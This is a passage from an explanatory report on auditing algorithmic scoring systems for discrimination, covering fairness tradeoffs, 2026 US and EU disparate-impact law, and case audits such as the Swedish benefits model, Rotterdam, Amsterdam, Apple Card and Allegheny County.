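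Usually the fairer alternative is less obvious. Many different models can predict about equally well while treating groups differently, so a maker can train a large number of them and look for one with a smaller gap. But a model's measured gap can be smaller just by chance. Suppose a lender trains 100 equally accurate models that all have a true gap of 10 percentage points in approval rates, and tests each on a different sample of 1,000 applicants from each group. If about half of applicants are approved, each measured gap has a standard error of 2.2 points. The smallest measured gap would be about 4.4 points, but the same model's gap on new applicants would be about 10. A lender that rejected this model after a second test would have done nothing wrong, even though its records would show that it had discarded a model that seemed fairer.

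The search can also lead to a less accurate score. In the official's county, the court detains 200 Black defendants and no white ones, and there are two ways to remove this gap. Restoring white defendants' arrests would lead the court to detain 200 people from each group, and would lower the overall Brier score from 0.154 to 0.148. Giving every Black defendant the average score of 20%, which every white defendant already has, would lead the court to detain nobody, and would raise the Brier score by 4%, to 0.160. This model would be acceptable under a rule that allowed a 5% loss of accuracy, even though it would hide the risk of another 200 people.

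Corbett-Davies and Goel offer a way to choose between the two. They argue that the disparities left by accurate scores and a single threshold are justified, because any other rule would detain more people for the same benefit to public safety. By this standard, restoring the arrests is the right correction. But it doesn't free any of the Black defendants, so people who care mainly about the number of Black people in jail may find it a poor remedy.

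Lenders also have a legal objection to the search. The Mortgage Bankers Association, an industry group, has asked a federal court to strike down New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule, arguing that it pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law prohibits (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). A lender could give the same reason for rejecting a model found by comparing racial outcomes. The objection is weaker when the better model is simply the more accurate one. The zip-code bank, for example, could switch to individual records without looking at anyone's race.

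### The law in late 2026

American federal policy has moved towards requiring proof of intent. Executive Order 14281, issued in April 2025, directed agencies to remove disparate impact from their guidance, regulations and enforcement. A year later, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) amended Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The bureau writes in *12 CFR Part 1002*, its page on the regulation, that it removed the "effects test" and that the Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability. The change took effect on July 21, 2026.

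The old official commentary said that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act might prohibit a practice with a disproportionate effect, even without intent, unless the practice met a legitimate need that the creditor could not reasonably meet as well by less disparate means. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, by NCLC, a consumer advocacy group that opposes the change, quotes the replacement. Neutral-looking criteria now violate the Act only if they work as proxies for protected characteristics and someone "designed or applied" them "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" based on those characteristics.

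Under the old wording, a regulator could point out that the zip-code bank refused 80% of Black applicants and 20% of white ones, then use applicants' credit histories to show that a better score was available. Under the new wording, the regulator has to prove that the bank chose zip codes in order to refuse Black applicants. A bank that chose them to save money would not violate the rule, even though it refused the same people. Proving intent requires records and testimony about the bank's choices, but regulators who no longer investigate on the basis of statistical gaps may have less reason to ask for those records.

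Courts may not accept the bureau's interpretation. The bureau says it is aligning the regulation with the statute's wording. NCLC replies that the Supreme Court read similar wording in employment law to cover disparate impact, and that regulators had read the credit statute the same way for about 50 years. The National Fair Housing Alliance has sued to overturn the rule. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed another lawsuit on October 29 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). The Federal Trade Commission has also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims (Berry, 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*).

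Mortgage applicants have more protection. The Supreme Court held in *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015) that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims. The federal housing department proposed repealing its disparate-impact regulation in January 2026, but a repeal would not remove the right to sue under the Act. Claimants must still show what the Court called "robust causality" between the lender's policy and the disparity, so a gap in the outcome data isn't enough.

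Xiang describes a 2019 housing department proposal specifically for algorithms. It would have let a lender defend its model by showing that no important input was a close proxy for a protected group and that the model predicted a valid objective such as credit risk. A lender could have met both conditions even if it had left out better information, and a very weak model could have counted as predictive. The department dropped the provision from its final rule in 2020.

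State laws differ on whether they require proof of intent. Maryland added protection against policies with a discriminatory effect to its fair housing law in May 2026, according to NCLC. An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act took effect on January 1, 2026. It bars employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating, and from using zip codes as a proxy for protected groups. An investigator needs to know the model's inputs to enforce the ban on zip codes. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act took effect on the same day but prohibits only AI developed or deployed with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and specifies that a disparate impact alone does not prove intent. After a complaint, the state's attorney general can demand descriptions of the training data, the inputs and outputs, and the measures used to evaluate the system.

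The European Union's AI Act goes furthest in requiring providers to create the evidence. It classifies most systems that assess people's creditworthiness, and some that assess the risk of reoffending, as high-risk. Providers of these systems must examine the training data for possible biases and document how they obtained and cleaned it. They must also record the main design choices, the reasons for them and what the system optimises, and keep this documentation for ten years. Market surveillance authorities can inspect the documentation and datasets, and can obtain the source code if other checks are not enough. Journalists and outside researchers do not get the same access.

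When the EU adopted the Act in 2024, it scheduled these duties to begin on August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2, 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring.

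## What have audits with different access found?

Few outside auditors get everything they ask for. Most have worked with what an agency agreed to release or had to release under a public records law, and their level of access has largely determined what they could conclude.

### Hiring audits without outcomes

Local Law 144, which the New York City Council passed in 2021, requires very little of auditors. It bars employers from using an automated hiring or promotion tool unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) explains that the audit must cover selection rates, scoring rates, median scores and impact ratios by race, sex and combinations of the two.

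A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) points out that this calculation is practical because it needs no true outcomes, but that equal ratios don't show that a tool evaluates applicants accurately. Without outcome data, these auditors can't check calibration or count false positives.

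The impact ratio would detect distortion poorly in the earlier examples. The zip-code bank approves 20% of Black applicants and 80% of white ones, a ratio of 0.25. If the bank used individual records, it would approve 58% and 82%, a ratio of 0.71, so even the accurate score falls short of the four-fifths guideline. The maker who used different cut-offs for the red and blue groups would get a perfect ratio of 1.

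For tools that produce scores, the law compares the share of each group that scores above the overall median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) object in *Local Law 144* that this measure misses differences elsewhere in the distribution, as does the comparison of average scores in an earlier draft of the rules. Suppose equal numbers of women and men apply for a job. Half of the women score 60 and half score 40, while half of the men score 90 and half score 10. The overall median is 50, half of each group scores above it, and both groups average 50. But an employer who interviews only applicants with scores of at least 80 will interview only men.

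The rules sometimes let an employer rely on data from other employers, which creates another source of error. In *P2NIA*, Garcia Bourrée, Lautraite and colleagues (2025) trained a model on Californian records to predict who earned more than $50,000. The share of men it predicted to be above that threshold differed from the share of women by one percentage point. When the researchers estimated this gap using people from another state, they missed the true gap by 13 points on average.

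In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law "ineffective" and criticised the city's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

### The Swedish benefits model

Auditors in Sweden had data on outcomes but no access to the model. In November, the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports (2024) and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet published an audit of a model that selects benefit claimants for investigation. The benefit is an allowance for parents who stay at home with a sick child. The Swedish Social Insurance Agency had refused the journalists' requests for three years, but they got a dataset from a supervisory body that had examined the model in 2018.

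The data covered 6,129 people whom the agency investigated in 2017 and showed whether each had made a mistake in their application. The model had selected 5,082 of them, and the agency had picked the other 1,047 at random. Because the random sample avoided the selective labels problem, Lighthouse Reports could scale it up to all 977,730 applicants and estimate how many people in each group had made no mistake. The journalists then calculated what share of these people the model had flagged in each group.

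The journalists' main results, expressed as ratios between groups, were:

| Groups compared | Chance of selection | Chance of selection for people without mistakes | Share of flagged people with mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women to men | Over 1.5 | Over 1.7 | 0.93 |
| Foreign to Swedish background | Nearly 2.5 | 2.4 | 1.20 |
| No degree to degree | 3.3 | Over 3 | 1.19 |
| Below to above median income | 3.0 | Over 3 | 1.09 |

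The false positive rates alone would suggest bias against all four groups in the left-hand position. Investigators found mistakes more often among flagged people with a foreign background than among those with a Swedish background, which an accurate score could produce if the first group contained more high-risk people. The model flagged women more often than men, but the last column shows that investigators found mistakes less often among flagged women than among flagged men. Gaebler and Goel's combined test would therefore indicate discrimination against women and be inconclusive about the other three groups.

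The random sample supports the finding about women because it showed no higher rate of mistakes among them, but it included only about 590 women and 460 men. If about a fifth of each group made mistakes, the sample could easily miss a true gap of up to about five percentage points. The model also selected only about 0.5% of applicants, so the numbers of women and men with very high risks matter most, and these are hard to infer from averages. A wider spread of risk among women could explain the extra selections, but it would usually make flagged women more likely than flagged men to have made mistakes.

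The agency had its own two-step fairness test. The first step compared each group's share of the random sample with its share of the people the model selected. A group failed if its share had doubled, halved or moved by more than 30 percentage points. The second step compared each failing group's share of the people selected with its share of the mistakes found. Lighthouse Reports applied both steps to the 2017 data and found that the model would have passed. It also calculated that the first step would allow the model to select nearly four times as many women as men.

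The auditors couldn't explain the disparities because the agency refused to release the code or even a list of inputs. Sweden's data protection authority opened an inspection in June 2025, and the agency stopped using the model during the inspection. Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model* reports that the authority then closed the case because the model was no longer in use. The audit of outcome data had helped end the model's use, but no one had publicly established what was wrong with it.

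Even less detailed data can support a legal claim that doesn't require intent. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) describes a 2021 investigation by the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights into a model used to detect fraud in childcare allowances. The institute had only a table of correct and incorrect decisions for each group, with no access to the model or its inputs. The analysis still served as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings.

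### Rebuilding COMPAS from partial features

After ProPublica's analysis, researchers studying COMPAS had scores, outcomes and a few features. In *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* (2020), Rudin, Wang and Coker used these to try to reconstruct part of the formula. They found that the scores didn't seem to depend linearly on age, although the company had described the model as linear. After they subtracted their estimate of the age component, the remaining score did not necessarily depend on race, except through criminal history.

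This weakens the inference that race must have influenced the scores directly, but it doesn't rule out such an influence. The researchers lacked many of the questionnaire answers, so they had to guess at the missing parts of the formula. If a score looks too low for someone with a long criminal record, the reason could be one of those answers, a typing error or a choice the company made. A list of the inputs the company used for that person would help show which.

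### Rotterdam's model without outcomes

Lighthouse Reports (2023) obtained the model that Rotterdam had used to choose welfare recipients for fraud investigations, along with its code and training data. The city had agreed to release the model but not the training data. It sent charts summarising each variable instead, and the journalists found the real records in the source code of the web page with the charts.

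The model used 315 inputs, including age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. It combined 500 decision trees into a score from 0 to 1, and the city investigated people in the top tenth of scores. To isolate the effect of gender, Lighthouse Reports made two copies of the training data, listed everyone as a man in one copy and as a woman in the other, and ran both through the model.

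The results differed from a simple comparison of groups. In the original records, women's scores averaged 0.01 higher than men's. When the journalists changed only gender, the gap grew to almost 0.02, so other characteristics had been offsetting about half of gender's effect. For parenthood, the simple comparison overstated the effect. Parents were almost 1.7 times as common above the threshold as in the data as a whole, but when the journalists made everyone a parent of one child, the factor was only 1.09. Most of the difference came from other characteristics that parents tend to share.

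Language had a larger effect. The model flagged 2.22 times as many people when the journalists set everyone's Dutch skills to poor as when they set them to good. Some of the invented people may have had combinations of characteristics that are rare in real life, but a second test on synthetic records gave mostly similar results.

The training data revealed problems that would have been hard to find by querying the model. The model's most important input was age, yet the data included only 52 people under 27, when a representative sample would have had about 880. About half of the people in the data had a fraud label, compared with 21% in a random sample of recipients. Many people in the data had come to investigators' attention through anonymous tips or through campaigns against particular groups, such as young men in one neighbourhood. If tips uncovered more fraud than campaigns did, and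 were more often about women, the model would have learned to associate women with fraud.

These are plausible causes of inaccurate scores, but the journalists couldn't measure the inaccuracy because the city withheld the fraud labels. They knew the model gave young people higher scores, but not whether young people with a given score committed fraud less often than older people with the same score. Internal documents showed only that the model was 50% better overall than choosing people at random.

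The code also contained a script that checked whether the model flagged some groups too often. The city said it had not used the script. The script is evidence that a programmer had thought about the risk, but it's weak evidence of intent because it doesn't show that anyone knew the result. Rotterdam said it had suspended the model in 2021 after similar internal assessments found bias that the city could not remove.

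### Amsterdam's attempt to correct a model

Amsterdam was much more open about a model it was developing to select welfare applications for investigation. It gave Lighthouse Reports the code and documentation. Data protection law prevented it from releasing individual records, so it ran the journalists' tests itself and sent them the totals. The totals covered eight demographic divisions in three datasets, before and after the city tried to correct the model. The resulting audit came out in 2025.

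The model used 15 features, which did not include an applicant's gender or ethnic background. Lighthouse Reports found that the original version flagged 53% of non-Dutch applicants and 35% of Dutch ones. Among people who didn't warrant an investigation, it flagged 44% of non-Dutch applicants and 26% of Dutch ones. But 33% of its flags on non-Dutch applicants were wrong, compared with 40% of its flags on Dutch applicants.

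These figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in the data and 47% of the Dutch ones warranted an investigation, so some conflict between the measures was unavoidable. But the labels may have been biased, because they came from caseworkers' judgements, which the city admitted were open to interpretation.

The city chose to equalise another measure, the share of each whole group that the model wrongly flagged. To do this, it changed the weight of each training example. Among applicants who warranted investigation, it gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to people with non-Western ones. It did the opposite among applicants who didn't warrant investigation. In tests on recent applications, this removed most of the gap.

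Then the city used the model on all new applications between June and August 2023, and the bias reversed. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also led to more investigations, but it didn't find problems much more reliably than caseworkers had. The city ended the project in November 2023.

The documents were especially useful for judging intent. Someone who saw only the two versions of the model would find that its makers had received results by nationality and then changed the training data in favour of non-Western applicants. That sequence resembles the one behind the official's second version of the pretrial score. The Amsterdam records showed which problem the change was meant to solve and how the city had measured it, but not why the bias reversed in the pilot.

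The audit also depended on the city's honesty and competence. Lighthouse Reports saw no sign that anyone had altered the totals, which largely matched confidential internal reports. But the city couldn't reproduce its original split of the data into training and test sets, and some of its new figures differed from those it had published by more than rounding could explain.

### The Apple Card inquiry

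A regulator can demand records that journalists have to request. In November 2019, a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that his credit limit on Apple's card was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. The New York State Department of Financial Services supervised Goldman Sachs, the bank that set the limits, and opened an investigation.

For its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021), the New York State Department of Financial Services reviewed several thousand pages of records, interviewed witnesses and complainants, and analysed data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants. The report says that men and women with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. The department found no evidence of deliberate discrimination or of unlawful disparate impact.

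The bank also explained its decision on each person who had complained to the department. The reasons included credit scores, income, existing debts and missed payments. Couples who thought of their finances as shared often had different credit files, for example because only one of them was named on the mortgage.

This is much stronger evidence about intent than a comparison of credit limits, because investigators looked for a policy of treating women differently and had the power to obtain one. It is weaker evidence that the scores were accurate. The applications came from the card's first three months, too short a time to learn much about who would repay. The department's statistical analysis therefore tested whether the bank treated similar applications alike, which a bank can do even with an inaccurate score. The zip-code bank would pass this test if the regulator counted zip code as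 a credit characteristic, because it treats Black and white applicants from the same zip code identically.

The department warned against overinterpreting the result. It wrote that unequal access to credit was a systemic problem and that credit scoring and the laws against discrimination in lending needed modernising.

### A technical fault in Allegheny County

One documented error came from the computer system that supplied a model's inputs. In August 2016 Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced a tool to help hotline workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. It used records of past welfare contacts, criminal justice and health care to score each family from 1 to 20. The county later discovered that some live database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so the tool calculated some scores from incorrect inputs.

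Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the score that workers had seen for each family with the score the model should have given. Most pairs of scores were equal or close. Some of the remaining differences arose because information about a case, such as who the alleged perpetrator is, can change after the call.

The comparison required the displayed scores, the model and the underlying records. Inspecting the model alone wouldn't have exposed the fault, because the model processed the zeros correctly. The zeros wouldn't necessarily have looked wrong either, since many families really do have no earlier contact with the authorities. Outcomes might have shown that some scores were too low, but not that a failed query was the cause. If the fault had mainly affected one group, it could have had an effect similar to that of the clerk's program that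 replaced white defendants' arrests with "unknown".

The hotline workers partly compensated for the fault, often ordering an investigation even when the displayed score was too low. They were somewhat less likely to do so when the fault had removed a warning that would have required a supervisor's approval to dismiss the case. The researchers say that such faults are not uncommon in these systems, but that few organisations are willing to disclose them.

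### Simulated audits with three levels of access

It is rarely possible to measure how wrong a real audit is, because nobody has the complete data to compare it with. Zaccour and colleagues solved this by simulating audits of models they had built. One model predicted reoffending among 25,835 people on parole in Georgia, and the other predicted public health insurance coverage for 221,702 people in New York State. They trained each model on 70% of the records and used the other 30% for a full audit of racial gaps. They then repeated the audit with worse data.

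Their auditors had one of three levels of access:

- Totals only, meaning the numbers of correct and incorrect predictions in each group.
- Individual records with the model's predictions, or the ability to obtain them by querying the model.
- Individual records without predictions, in which case the auditor knew the type of model and its settings and had to train a copy.

The researchers counted an estimate as reliable if it fell within the 95% confidence interval from the full audit. They also created versions of both models with a much larger racial gap. For auditors who had records and predictions, the share of reliable estimates was:

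| Problem with the data | Reoffending, small gap | Reoffending, large gap | Health coverage, small gap | Health coverage, large gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only 30% of the records | 72% | 65% | 70% | 64% |
| One feature missing | 93% | 12% | 61% | 51% |
| 1% of key values missing for the disadvantaged group | 95% | 86% | 61% | 49% |
| 5% of key values missing for the disadvantaged group | 73% | Under 1% | 50% | 5% |
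| Synthetic records | 7% or less | Under 1% | 7% or less | Under 1% |

An estimate outside the interval could still lead to the right conclusion. With at least 1,000 complete records, serious misreadings were unlikely when the gap was large but more likely when it was small. When the true gap in predicted reoffending was seven percentage points, more than 10% of samples of 1,000 people indicated bias against the wrong group, as did 25% of samples of 500.

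Missing features affected the measured gap when the auditor had to query the model with incomplete records, and they made a large true gap look smaller. Removing features had no effect when the data already included the model's predictions. An auditor can see that a sample is small or that some cells are blank, but may never learn that a whole column is missing if the maker hasn't listed the model's inputs. Researchers have suggested that ProPublica's COMPAS data had this problem.

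Auditors who trained their own copy of the model did about as well as those with predictions when their final samples were the same size, but they needed extra records for training. In the reoffending case, they would have needed about 160% more data to get 90% of estimates within the interval. Missing data also affected their estimates more. When only 1% of the key values were missing for the disadvantaged group, an average of 25% of their estimates were reliable, compared with 72% for auditors who had predictions.

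Totals remained surprisingly useful after the researchers added random noise to protect people's privacy. They used differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's record can affect what an organisation publishes. A setting called epsilon controls the noise, which changes each count by an average of two people at 0.5 and twenty at 0.05. With the full audit sets and an epsilon of 0.5, every estimate was reliable. In a sample of 1,000, only 41% of estimates were reliable for the reoffending model with the large gap and 8% for the corresponding health model, but the errors were still unlikely to mislead an auditor about the direction of the gap.

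Synthetic records, which a computer program generates to resemble those of real people, did far worse. The researchers tested four such programs. Data from one always showed no racial gap, whether or not one existed. Data from the other three showed a gap but understated it.

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues propose getting around this by telling the generator to preserve the relationships between group, outcome and prediction, along with 12 randomly chosen pairs of variables. That should give accurate error rates for each group. It would do little to detect a distorted score, because those three variables are the only ones an oblivious measure uses. To expose the official, the synthetic records would also have to preserve how prior arrests relate to reoffending among white defendants with the same score, and a maker who generates the records could leave that relationship out.

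All the simulated audits measured gaps between two groups, which Zaccour and colleagues call one of the simplest auditing tasks. Finding information that a score has lost is harder because it requires accurate features and enough people at each score. For that purpose, the sample sizes that worked in the simulations are therefore closer to a minimum than a recommendation.

### When demographic data are incomplete

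Every test so far requires knowing who belongs to which group, but many organisations don't collect this information or have it for only some people. The missing records can create an apparent disparity. Suppose a jail records the race of everyone it detains, while a court records it for only half of those it releases. In the pretrial example, the court detained 200 of 1,000 Black defendants. The records would identify only 600 of them as Black, the 200 detained and half of the 800 released, so the detention rate would appear to be 33% instead of 20%.

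Auditors may also be unable to study combinations of characteristics. The Swedish data came as five separate versions, one for each characteristic, and the journalists couldn't link them. They could compare women with men, and people born abroad with people born in Sweden, but couldn't tell whether the model was especially likely to flag women born abroad.

*What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (Tomar, 2025) tested whether missing race and sex labels change what an audit recommends. Each audit compared several methods of making a model fairer and recommended one. When Tomar hid between 20% and 100% of the labels from those methods, the recommendation changed in 37.3% of comparisons.

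Even with complete labels, the recommendation changed in 53.8% of comparisons when Tomar reran the audit with a different random seed. The reruns also drew different samples of people, so this figure isn't strictly comparable with the one for missing labels. Still, an auditor who reported only the missing-label figure would blame missing labels for instability that the audit already had. Tomar proposes that auditors publish a baseline of this kind beside each result and list the methods they considered.

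Tomar hid the demographic labels only while building and adjusting the models, and used complete labels to measure the results. An auditor of a real score who lacks the labels can't measure results that way, so the experiment doesn't show that auditors can manage without demographic data.

Complete labels don't prevent every misreading either. One method, the adjustment that Hardt and colleagues proposed to achieve equalized odds, lowered accuracy by 13.3 percentage points for both the whole population and the group with the lowest accuracy. An auditor who reported only the narrower gap between groups would present the result as an improvement.

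### Which conclusions each kind of access has supported

None of these audits showed that anyone had deliberately distorted a score to harm or favour a group. Only the Apple Card investigators had the legal power to look for such a motive, and they found no evidence of one. In Amsterdam, the makers changed a score with particular nationalities in mind, but they documented the change as a correction.

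| What the auditors held | Audit | What they established | What remained open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection or scoring rates by group | Hiring tools under New York City's Local Law 144 | Whether the tool selects groups at different rates | Whether the scores are accurate for any group |
| Selections, groups and outcomes, with a random sample | Swedish benefits model | The model flagged women more often than men, and investigators found mistakes among them less often | Which inputs caused this, and why the agency used them |
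| Scores, outcomes and some features | Reconstruction of COMPAS | The score didn't appear to be linear in age, and need not depend on race beyond age and criminal history | The full formula and the role of the missing answers |
| Model, code and training data, without outcomes | Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model | Gender and poor Dutch raised scores, and the training data had few young people | Whether people with the same score committed fraud at the same rate in each group |
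| Code, documents and totals that the city calculated | Amsterdam's welfare model | The city reweighted the data to reduce a bias, which reversed in the pilot | Why it reversed, and whether the totals were exactly right |
| Internal records, interviews and data on applicants | Apple Card | The bank treated men and women with similar credit files alike, and investigators found no sign of intent | Whether the scores predicted repayment equally well for men and women |
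| Displayed scores, the model and the underlying records | Allegheny County's child-welfare tool | Failed database queries had changed some scores | Whether the fault affected some groups more than others |
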